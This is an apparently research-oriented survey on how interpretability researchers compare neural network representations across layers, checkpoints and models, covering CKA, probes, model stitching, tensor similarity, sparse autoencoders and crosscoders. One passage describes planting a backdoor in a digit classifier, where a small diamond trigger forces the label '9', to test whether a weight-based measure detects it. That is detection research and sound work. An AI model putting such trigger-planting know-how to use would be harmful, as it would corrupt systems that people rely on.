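| The model's own correct answers, collected once | 2.40% |
| The model's own correct answers, collected repeatedly | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.1% |

Since the training did not include the test facts, the increase is good evidence that some of them were already in the model but hard to retrieve. Some of the new answers may instead be better guesses based on related facts. The text collection is only a proxy for Qwen's training data. The model still failed on about 90% of the test facts, which it may never have learned.

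### Added, erased, harder to reach or re-encoded

If a model's hidden state for Australia drifts during training, the model may have learned the country's capital or forgotten it. It may also still store the fact but be less able to recall it, or encode the fact along a different direction and answer as before. All of these changes can produce the same cosine distance, and even a score that compares relations among inputs doesn't show which one occurred.

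Testing the same fact in several ways at both checkpoints can narrow down the possibilities. The table lists the expected results in simple cases, with the earlier checkpoint first. "Other ways of asking" includes paraphrases, hints, step-by-step prompts and many sampled answers.

| What happened to the fact | Usual question | Other ways of asking | Probe trained afresh at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
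| Training added it | Wrong, right | Wrong, right | Fails, succeeds |
| Training made it easier to reach | Wrong, right | Right, right | Succeeds, succeeds |
| Training made it harder to reach | Right, wrong | Right, right | Succeeds, succeeds |
| Training erased it | Right, wrong | Right, wrong | Succeeds, fails |
| Training re-encoded it | Right, right | Right, right | Succeeds, succeeds |

A researcher can detect re-encoding by applying both the old probe and a newly trained one to the new states. If the old probe fails while the new one succeeds, the information is still there but along a different direction.

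Erasure is the hardest to establish, because a probe can fail to find a fact that is still in the weights if the model no longer brings it into the hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgetting they observed may be a failure of recall, but they did not test this. One could test it by adapting the training experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The Qwen model would be trained by reinforcement learning on facts unrelated to the ones it forgot, then checked to see how many of the forgotten facts return. Those that returned were probably still in the model. The rest might be gone, or might need some other method to recover.

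An intervention could also show where recall failed. If the fine-tuned model no longer names Italy as Milan's country, a researcher could copy the layer-14 state at "Milan" from the old checkpoint into the new model. If the new model then answered "Italy", its later layers could still use the old state, and the problem would be in how the new model computes that state. If the answer stayed wrong, the later layers might have changed, or the two checkpoints might encode places differently. Copying the new state into the old model would help separate these cases, because if the old model still answered "Italy", the new state would still contain the information the old model's later layers use.

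## Can similar representations serve different functions, and different ones the same function?

A similarity measure compares only hidden states, but a network's output also depends on the weights applied to them. Two networks with identical hidden states can therefore give different answers, and two networks whose hidden states are arranged differently can give the same answer to every input. In practice, how closely similarity in hidden states matches similarity in function depends on how much training constrains the networks.

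### The same outputs from different hidden states

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out this freedom exactly for a network with two layers and no nonlinear functions. One matrix turns the input $x$ into a hidden state $h=W_1x$, and another turns the hidden state into the output $W_2h$. We can multiply the first matrix by any invertible matrix $Q$ and let the second matrix undo the change:

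$$W_2Q^{-1}\,QW_1x=W_2W_1x$$

The output stays the same for every input, but the hidden state is now $Qh$. If $Q$ rotates the four example points by 90 degrees, the row cosine between old and new states is 0. If $Q$ instead stretches them tenfold along one axis, CKA is 0.71. A researcher could mistake either score for evidence that what the network does has changed.

CCA would score both changes at 1, but another kind of change affects CCA too. The hidden layer can carry details of the input that the task doesn't require, as long as the second layer cancels them. If two networks carry different details, no linear change can make their hidden states match.

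Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly but produce hidden states that form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. The hierarchy cannot be inferred from the similarities between those states.

In the same study, the weights also wandered at random among perfect solutions. RSA scores between unconstrained solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. A linear decoder trained on the initial hidden states soon failed, even though the network's outputs stayed the same. This is an extreme case of drift that only re-encodes information.

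Identical representations can also serve different functions, because we can keep $W_1$ and change $W_2$. Two language models could have the same vector at "is" in "The capital of France is", with one model's output head turning it into "Paris" and the other's into "Lyon". Every similarity measure would still give the two vectors a perfect score.

### Why noise in the weights restricts the choice

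Ordinary training doesn't produce elephants, so Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that might rule them out. Good performance on new data doesn't rule them out, because all networks with the same product $W_2W_1$ perform equally well. Robustness to input noise doesn't either, because the expected extra loss from such noise is proportional to $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$, where $Q$ again cancels out.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. Errors in the second matrix matter more when the hidden states are large, and errors in the first matrix matter more when the second is large. For suitably scaled noise, the part of the extra loss that depends on the choice of weights is proportional to

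$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. In one dimension, a hidden state of size $q$ requires a readout weight of $1/q$ to keep the output at 1. The sum is then $q^2+1/q^2$, which is 2 when $q$ is 1 and about 100 when $q$ is 10. Rotating the hidden states changes neither term. The most robust solutions therefore differ only by rotations and reflections, and they all have the same table of dot products between inputs. In the hierarchy task, that table reflects the hierarchy.

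Minimising the total size of the weights also fixes the table, but usually at different values, because the result depends more on the statistics of the inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore score below 1 if each was trained under a different one of these pressures. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it should push real networks toward this restricted set. Similarity scores are therefore more meaningful than the elephant example suggests, provided the networks were trained under the same pressure.

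Nonlinear networks have this freedom too. Braun and colleagues trained a network with a nonlinear hidden layer on handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden states for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. They also made changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as duplicating neurons or adding neurons that have no effect on the output. When they added noise to the weights, these versions generally lost accuracy faster than the original, as the linear theory would suggest.

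### Easy features take up most of the variance

The geometry of hidden states can also mislead when nobody has rearranged them. One example is an experiment reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) and discussed in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A small network received 32 binary inputs and had to give two outputs: an easy one, which copied a single input, and a hard one, which indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even.

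The network learned to output both an easy feature and a hard one perfectly, even on inputs it hadn't trained on. The same kind of linear classifier computed each output from the last hidden layer, so the two features had equivalent roles there. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%.

CKA makes the imbalance worse because it multiplies the variances of matching directions. Suppose a layer had only two directions, one for each feature, and the easy feature had ten times the variance of the hard one. Replacing the hard feature with unrelated noise of the same variance would leave CKA at 0.99, while replacing the easy one in the same way would lower it to 0.01.

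Comparisons between trained networks showed the same problem. Under RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another. When each network learned several features, networks trained on hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

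A high score in such a case isn't wrong, because the networks do share the easy computation, but it reveals little about the rest.

Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two causes. One is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other cause is that a hard feature can have several encodings. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which require different intermediate features. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its inputs, the gap disappeared.

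The variance of the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A researcher who watched only the largest changes in the hidden states during training might have concluded that the network was still learning the easy feature.

The researchers found similar biases in transformers, where features took up more variance if the model had to output them earlier or if they were common in the training data. If this carries over to stored facts, a model may reliably give the capital of a small country but represent it more weakly than the capital of France. But the biases also depended on the architecture, the optimiser and the task, and they sometimes reversed, so we can't assume their direction in a large model.

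Changing the similarity measure doesn't easily fix this. A measure that weights all directions equally, such as CCA, would mostly compare noise, because most directions in the small network were irrelevant to its two outputs. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use methods that favour high variance to choose which features to test. Researchers could therefore confirm the role of every feature they test and still miss an important one.

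An extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result contains the right information, but nobody can read it without the key. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why trained networks learn simpler encodings. Still, it shows that a system can use information that no ordinary probe would find.

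### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

An extreme input that two layers share can push their CKA close to 1. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that an extreme input in only one of two otherwise identical representations can push it close to 0. If we move one of $n$ points further and further away, CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

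$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{r}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the original position of the moved point, measured from the mean, and $r$ is the effective dimension. For the four example points, the limit is 0.47. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 48 and a moved point of typical length, the limit is 0.0007, even though 9,999 of the vectors are unchanged.

The same thing can happen with a whole class of inputs. Davari and colleagues used a network that sorts small photos into ten classes. In its last hidden layer, they shifted the representations of all the images in one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. The same linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both the original and the shifted representations, but CKA between them dropped to nearly 0.

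They then retrained the network to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores they chose across its layers, while penalising changes in its outputs. They made the plots of scores look like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot.

| Target pattern of linear CKA between layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% |
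| All layers different | 85.4% |
| Pictures of objects and figures | 85.3–85.7% |

The training setup did not specify how the network should reach these patterns. In the version with all layers alike, training moved some images of a single class far from all the other images, much as in the theorem.

Davari and colleagues say they don't want to discredit CKA, and that many applications may never encounter some of these changes. They advise the most caution when researchers don't know how a model was trained. Language models do have something similar that occurs naturally, called massive activations. The size of these activations depends heavily on a model's design, so a CKA score that includes first tokens could differ greatly between models of equal ability.

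In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them to maximize their similarity scores with recordings from monkeys' brains. They then tested whether a decoder could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the adjusted numbers.

In one dataset, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. Numbers adjusted to resemble the neural recordings reached a CKA close to 1, but a decoder was less accurate at telling which feature the monkey was attending to from these numbers than from the recordings. In some other datasets, the decoder did better on the adjusted numbers than on the recordings. For a version of Procrustes, a score of 0.5 was good enough in one dataset, while another required more than 0.8.

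Cloos and colleagues also adjusted the numbers for two measures at once. In the dataset they used, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. A high Procrustes score is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than a high CKA score. The adjusted numbers did not come from a network that performs a task, so these results show what is possible at a given score, not how often it happens in trained models.

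### When similarity does guarantee something

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give conditions under which similar representations must support the same tasks. They count two representations as equivalent if a permitted kind of map can reconstruct each one exactly from the other. A readout can then extract the same information from either one, using the map to convert between them. This holds for every task in which the input determines the answer.

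Which information counts as usable depends on which maps are allowed. The stretched copy of the four points is equivalent to the original if any linear map is allowed, but not if only rotations and overall scaling are. Almudévar and Ortega measure the share of each representation's variance that the best allowed map can reconstruct from the other, and use the lower share as a score between 0 and 1.

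The measure of shared function is model stitching. A trained map carries the hidden states of network A into network B, whose remaining layers finish the task. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by B's own accuracy, again taking the lower of the scores for A into B and B into A.

Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, those with nearly perfect reconstruction almost always had a stitching score above 0.95. Many pairs with poor reconstruction also stitched well, because two networks can keep what the task needs and discard different details. In the simplest networks, CKA explained 94% of the variation in the reconstruction score, and RSA explained 91%. But CKA is only a proxy for shared function. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that on specially constructed images, CKA could differ considerably from a score based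 on stitching.

The guarantee also requires exact reconstruction, and even a small error can matter a great deal. In the network that learned an easy and a hard feature, the hard one accounted for about 5% of the variance. A representation that lost only this feature could still have a reconstruction score of about 0.95, but a stitched network using it would predict the hard output no better than by guessing.

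These results don't contradict those of Braun and colleagues, because the two papers define function differently. Braun and colleagues define it as what the network outputs, while Almudévar and Ortega define it as what a suitable readout could extract. If one output head turns a vector into "Paris" and another turns the same vector into "Lyon", the two models have different functions under the first definition and the same function under the second. The guarantee therefore applies to the knowledge that can be decoded, not to what the model expresses or uses.

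Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of it, which can help researchers choose what to test. If the hidden states of two models support naming a country's capital equally well, they also support naming the capital's continent equally well. The reverse doesn't follow, so testing only continents can't show whether the models share knowledge of capitals.

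Harvey and colleagues, who showed that CKA measures the average agreement between linear readouts, also give a version for a single question. Let $z$ list the right answer for each input as a number. With both matrices centred, the agreement between the two readouts is proportional to

$$z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$$

The CKA between the stretched four points and their damaged copy, in which the third and fourth prompts have identical vectors, is above 0.999. But if $z$ is 1 for the third prompt, −1 for the fourth and 0 for the others, the expression is 0, because the damaged copy doesn't distinguish those two prompts. A researcher interested in capitals could choose $z$ to represent them instead of relying on the average.

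The average in CKA also treats each input's answer as unrelated to the others, so it mostly covers arbitrary labels. Real questions can share an answer, as when ten wordings of the France question all have the answer "Paris".

Harvey and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for Procrustes distance. When the distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, the best linear readouts from them also give similar results on average. Similar results on average imply a small distance only if the difference between the two tables of dot products is concentrated in a few directions.

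### Comparing weights instead of hidden states

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares the functions that two sets of weights compute, without using hidden states. Its method, tensor similarity, works for networks whose only nonlinear operation is multiplication. Such a network is a polynomial, so its coefficients determine its output for every input.

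Different weights can still describe the same polynomial. One network might compute $x_1x_2$ and another $x_2x_1$, which in matrix form are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine between these matrices is 0, although they define the same function. Averaging each matrix with its transpose gives the same result for both, so the cosine becomes 1. Tensor similarity applies this averaging to the whole network before taking the cosine. It equals 1 only if the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. Inserting a matrix between layers and then undoing it doesn't change the similarity, because the network still computes the same function.

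The researchers tested it on a backdoor. They trained a network to recognise digits in photos of house numbers, then continued training with some images that had a small black diamond in the corner and the label "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of the images with a diamond and worked normally on ordinary images. The table shows how clearly each measure separated the checkpoints before the backdoor from those after it, with higher values meaning a sharper separation.

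| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine between the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best but required knowing about the diamond in advance. Tensor similarity needed no images and could also show which output had changed.

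Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied this measure to 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model. It showed several phases of training, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. There was no known change to check these phases against, so this is weaker evidence than the backdoor test.

This version of tensor similarity averages over random inputs from a normal distribution, whereas real text consists of a limited set of token vectors. Two models could therefore differ on random inputs and still answer every prompt the same way. Tensor similarity also compares what two networks compute, so it doesn't show which layer holds a fact.

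### Which assumptions do language models meet?

Most of these results come from small networks or image models, and language models meet their assumptions only in part.

| Result | What it assumes | Do language models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix can go between two layers | Linear layers, with no residual connection or normalisation | Not in the residual stream |
| Small weights fix the geometry | A two-layer linear network at its optimum | Partly: weight decay is common, but the proof doesn't cover transformers |
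| Easy features dominate the variance | Nothing formal; the evidence comes from experiments | Small transformers show it, but it is untested for stored facts |
| Equivalent representations support the same tasks | The prompt determines the hidden states, and reconstruction is exact | The first condition holds; the second rarely will |
| CKA averages the agreement between readouts | Linear readouts and unrelated answers | The formula holds for any hidden states, but real answers are often related |
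| Tensor similarity identifies equal functions | Multiplication as the only nonlinear operation | Most current models don't |

The residual stream greatly limits which matrices can be inserted without changing what the model computes. In pre-norm models such as Llama and Qwen, the weights can undo a rotation exactly, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, which the normalisation step rescales. A stretch changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and no fixed weights can fully correct for that.

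Any such rotation must be the same at every layer, because the layers share the stream. If we rotate the states after layers 19 and 20 the same way, the cosine, distance and CKA between them don't change. Such a rotation therefore can't explain a high or low score between two layers of one model.

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to produce a value vector, then multiplies the weighted sum of these value vectors by a second matrix. As in the linear network, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two can change the value vectors without changing the head's output. This makes similarity scores for value vectors harder to interpret than scores for the residual stream.

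Some direct evidence also suggests that geometry and behaviour are related in language models. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) compared how Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions in different languages. Pairs of languages with more similar answers also tended to have more similar hidden states for translated sentences, after subtracting the similarity of unrelated sentences. The study covered only some layers and does not claim a causal link. Closely related languages share many words, which could make both the answers and the hidden states more alike.

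## Does following individual features across layers show more than comparing whole vectors?

Suppose two layers each encode ten unrelated features with equal variance, and five of the ten are the same in both. Linear CKA between the layers is 0.5 no matter which five they share, so the score can't show whether the name of a capital is one of the five.

Researchers can also split each hidden state into features and track which ones persist, appear, vanish or move to another layer. This can show what changed as well as how much. But the features come from a second trained model, which adds its own errors.

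### How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on stored hidden states while the language model stays fixed. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature activations $f$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Training pushes $\hat h$ toward $h$ and keeps most entries of $f$ at zero, so each state becomes a sum of a few active features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and its activation is how much of that direction the state contains. At "France", the active features might represent European countries, the word "France" and the start of a question about geography.

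The list has many more entries than the hidden state has coordinates because, according to the superposition hypothesis, models store the extra features by letting their directions overlap.

An autoencoder never reconstructs the hidden state perfectly, and we can't follow a feature that it leaves out. Training penalises squared error, so leaving out a low-variance feature adds the least error. If the name of a capital accounts for little of the variance, an autoencoder may miss it much as CKA does.

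### Three ways to link features across depth

Researchers often train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so feature 12 at layer 19 has nothing to do with feature 12 at layer 20. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, pair them up by their weights, without running any text through the model. In its simplest form, the method looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance between the decoder directions $d_i$ of the two layers:

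$$\min_\pi\sum_i\|d_i^{A}-d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\|^2$$

They first multiply each direction by its feature's activation threshold, which grows with depth as the hidden states get longer. This improved the matches.

They tested the method on Gemma 2, using autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer. They had another language model judge whether the written descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. For features that started at layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no matched features had the same meaning.

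The autoencoders may have caused that early break. The average number of active features was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, so the matching paired features from very different decompositions. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more even sparsity across layers, the matched features predicted the next layer's states much better.

Similar directions tend to have similar meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatic descriptions of matched features and found an average similarity of 0.68 for the strongest matches and 0.16 for the weakest. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. However, the strongest matches in the first comparison were almost all single-token features, such as those for the names "Cruz" and "Matt", so they provide little evidence about features for facts.

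Training one autoencoder on all the layers avoids the need for matching features between layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) does this, mainly with Pythia models, by treating the vector for a token after each layer as a separate training example. Each feature then has the same direction at every layer, so a researcher can read off the layers where it is active. But if the model encodes the same property along a different direction in a later layer, it will look as if one feature vanished and another appeared.

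A crosscoder allows for such a change of direction. It reads the hidden states from several layers together and produces one shared list of activations, but has a separate decoder for each layer:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}h_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat h_c=W^c_{\text{dec}}f+b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $c$ is the layer, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A feature has a separate decoder vector at each layer, so it can point in one direction at layer 19 and another at layer 20. If its decoder vector is close to zero at one of them, researchers usually take the feature to be absent there. The same formula works if $c$ is a checkpoint or a different model.

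With any of these methods, persistence is the least informative result, because the residual stream carries a feature forward unless a layer removes it. Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer by converting its features into their matches at the next layer and rebuilding the state from those. Beyond layer 10, this reduced accuracy only slightly. But in the early layers it did worse than passing on the rebuilt state from the layer before without any matching, and it eventually did only about as well. To show that layer 20 did something to a feature for "Paris", one would need to find that the feature first appears there, or measure how far layer 20's update points along the feature's direction.

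### Features that change layers during training

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, give the most detailed picture of features across both depth and training. They trained a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The model had 12 layers and vectors of 192 coordinates, and it trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the data. They then trained an autoencoder with 960 features for each sampled combination of layer and epoch, on the vectors of a special token that the model uses to classify the image.

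To follow a feature from its reference point to another layer or epoch, they used rank correlation to compare which test images activated it most in each place. They calculated the correlation in two ways and kept the higher score. The first applied the original autoencoder to the other layer or epoch, which fails if the feature's direction has changed. The second looked for the best match among the features of the autoencoder trained on that layer or epoch, which fails if that autoencoder didn't learn the feature.

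They then compared the results with CKA, taking layer 8 after the first epoch as the reference. CKA showed a general trend in similarity over the other layers and epochs, but it did not reveal the various paths that individual features took from the same starting point. Elsewhere in the study, some features stayed near one layer, some spread over many, and some migrated, meaning the layer where they were easiest to detect changed during training.

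Features mostly migrated toward earlier layers, and they did so early in training. At the reference points with the strongest migration, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. No more than 4% of the features from any reference point moved more than one layer deeper. Features in deep layers settled first. The share of active features that responded mainly to one class of image rose from 70 of 825 with epoch 1 as the reference to 461 of 1,406 with epoch 300. Järve and colleagues saw no notable link between a feature's type and how it moved.

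The direction of movement is probably more reliable than the percentages. A feature counts as spread if its localisation score is below 0.5, which under the study's formula happens once it is detectable in about four of the 12 layers at a time. Spread features cannot count as migrating, so the percentages leave out many features in a network whose residual stream keeps them visible for many layers. The cutoff for "detectable" is half of the feature's own second-highest similarity, so a feature whose best match anywhere is only 0.2 would still get a path, based on scores above 0.1. Choosing the best of up to 960 candidates also raises the scores, and measuring by how much would require a shuffled baseline.

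Järve and colleagues acknowledge that stronger claims would need several random seeds. Their result also shows where a feature is easiest to detect, which may not be the layer that computes it. An equivalent study of a language model could test whether a feature for a country's capital becomes detectable at layer 25 first and at layer 18 later in training.

### Features through the training of a language model

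Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features through the pretraining of three language models with about a billion parameters each. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of two or three checkpoints at a time and studied how the models learn subject-verb agreement.

For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much setting the feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided each effect by the total over the checkpoints:

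$$\text{share}_c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

The table shows this for five features of Pythia-1B at checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
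| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tended to detect particular tokens, and later ones grammatical categories. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed flat, but new features kept gaining influence up to 286 billion tokens. Comparing whole vectors could have shown that the hidden states were still changing, but not that the model was coming to rely on different features for the same answers.

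In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, the most influential features overlapped more between languages after 341 billion training tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. The increase was clearest for languages written in Latin script. Most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets. High similarity between the whole vectors of translations would not reveal this.

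The shares don't show how large an effect was or whether it helped or hurt the model. They use absolute values, so a feature that helped the model early on and hurt it later could get equal shares. The effects are also gradient-based estimates, not measurements from full interventions, and the researchers labelled the features by hand.

### How much depends on the autoencoder?

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer can find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Those with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The same overlap between autoencoders for layers 19 and 20 would therefore not be evidence that layer 20 had changed anything. Matching features between layers requires a baseline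 from autoencoders trained on the same layer.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size and sparsity. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that, in one model, 49 to 73% of an autoencoder's features had a close match in larger autoencoders, with a cosine of at least 0.7. When two autoencoders had the same size but different sparsity, 50 to 76% of features matched.

The instability affects some features much more than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the states and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. But groups of them tended to span the same small set of directions across seeds,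 so following a group may be safer than following a single unstable feature.

The same approach helps when a feature splits. Suppose layer 19 has one feature for capital cities and the autoencoder for layer 20 has two, one for European capitals and one for the rest. If the old direction is the sum of the two new ones, and those are perpendicular and equal in length, its cosine with each is 0.71. One-to-one matching would pair the old feature with one of them and count the other as new, even though the model may have changed nothing. If the feature split into three in the same way, each cosine would be 0.58, and with a threshold of 0.7 the original feature would seem to have vanished. Comparing the old direction with the space the new ones span would give a perfect match in both cases.

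Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Researchers who find a plausible feature in an early checkpoint should therefore compare it with what the same method finds in an untrained copy of the model.

### False "new" features in crosscoders

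Crosscoders avoid the need to match features, but the usual way of training them can make a feature look new when the original model already had it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the original Gemma 2 2B with its chat version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A standard crosscoder classed 3,176 features as existing only in the chat model, because their decoder vectors for the original model were close to zero. Most of these features were also present in the original model.

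The cause is the penalty that keeps the features sparse, known as an L1 penalty. For each active feature, it adds the activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors to the training loss. Take a feature with an activation of 1 that contributes an amount $a$ to one model's state. The crosscoder chooses a decoder length $b$ to minimise

$$(a-b)^2+\lambda b$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The best choice is $b=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a feature that contributes 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the original gets lengths of 2.5 and 0. It looks exclusive to the chat model, although training only strengthened it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

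The other fault, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is no lower for one shared feature than for two separate ones. When its activation is 1, a feature with a decoder length of 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 2 in total. The crosscoder may therefore represent a shared concept as one that disappeared and another that emerged. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

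To detect both faults, they take a feature's direction in the chat model and calculate the amount of it that best explains the original model's states. They divide this by the amount that best explains the chat model's states. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. Training then no longer penalizes decoder length in itself, and two separate features use two of the limited activations, while a shared feature would use one. Most of the features this version classified as exclusive to the chat model passed the test. One of them activates when a user states something false.

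An intervention by Minder and colleagues supported this. They added features from the chat model to the original model's states at layer 13, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used decoder lengths to rank the features by how exclusive to the chat model they appeared. With BatchTopK, adding the top half of 3,176 features removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions near the start of the answer, while adding the bottom half removed 6%. With the standard penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

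A BatchTopK crosscoder still can't distinguish a feature that training created from an existing one that now responds to different inputs. It also misses a lot, since over whole answers, the part of the chat model's states that the crosscoder failed to rebuild recovered slightly more of the chat model's behaviour than the crosscoder's features did.

Bayazit and colleagues used the older kind of penalty. A feature with a decoder length of zero at a checkpoint can't have any effect there, so their shares could have the same fault. Some features that seem to emerge late, perhaps including the one for prepositions, may have existed earlier in a weaker form. Repeating the analysis with BatchTopK would show how many of them did.

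### Using neurons instead

Most of these problems come from training a second model to find the features. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this may be unnecessary because the network's own neurons are understandable. A feed-forward neuron already has a direction, which is the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

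In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata warns that the number depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and concluded that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

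Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, which explains why it responds to two seemingly unrelated questions. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

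The main evidence against following individual neurons is how many there are to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token so that prediction loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose about twentyfold. This increase makes a full account of one prediction much longer, though it doesn't make any single neuron harder to understand.

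Comparing checkpoints by their neurons would remove the dependence on an autoencoder's size and seed. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is the same unit before and after fine-tuning, and in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap use this to compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its earlier version. What a neuron detects can still change, and Cammarata describes one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Neurons in separately trained models would still need to be matched, because they have no common order.

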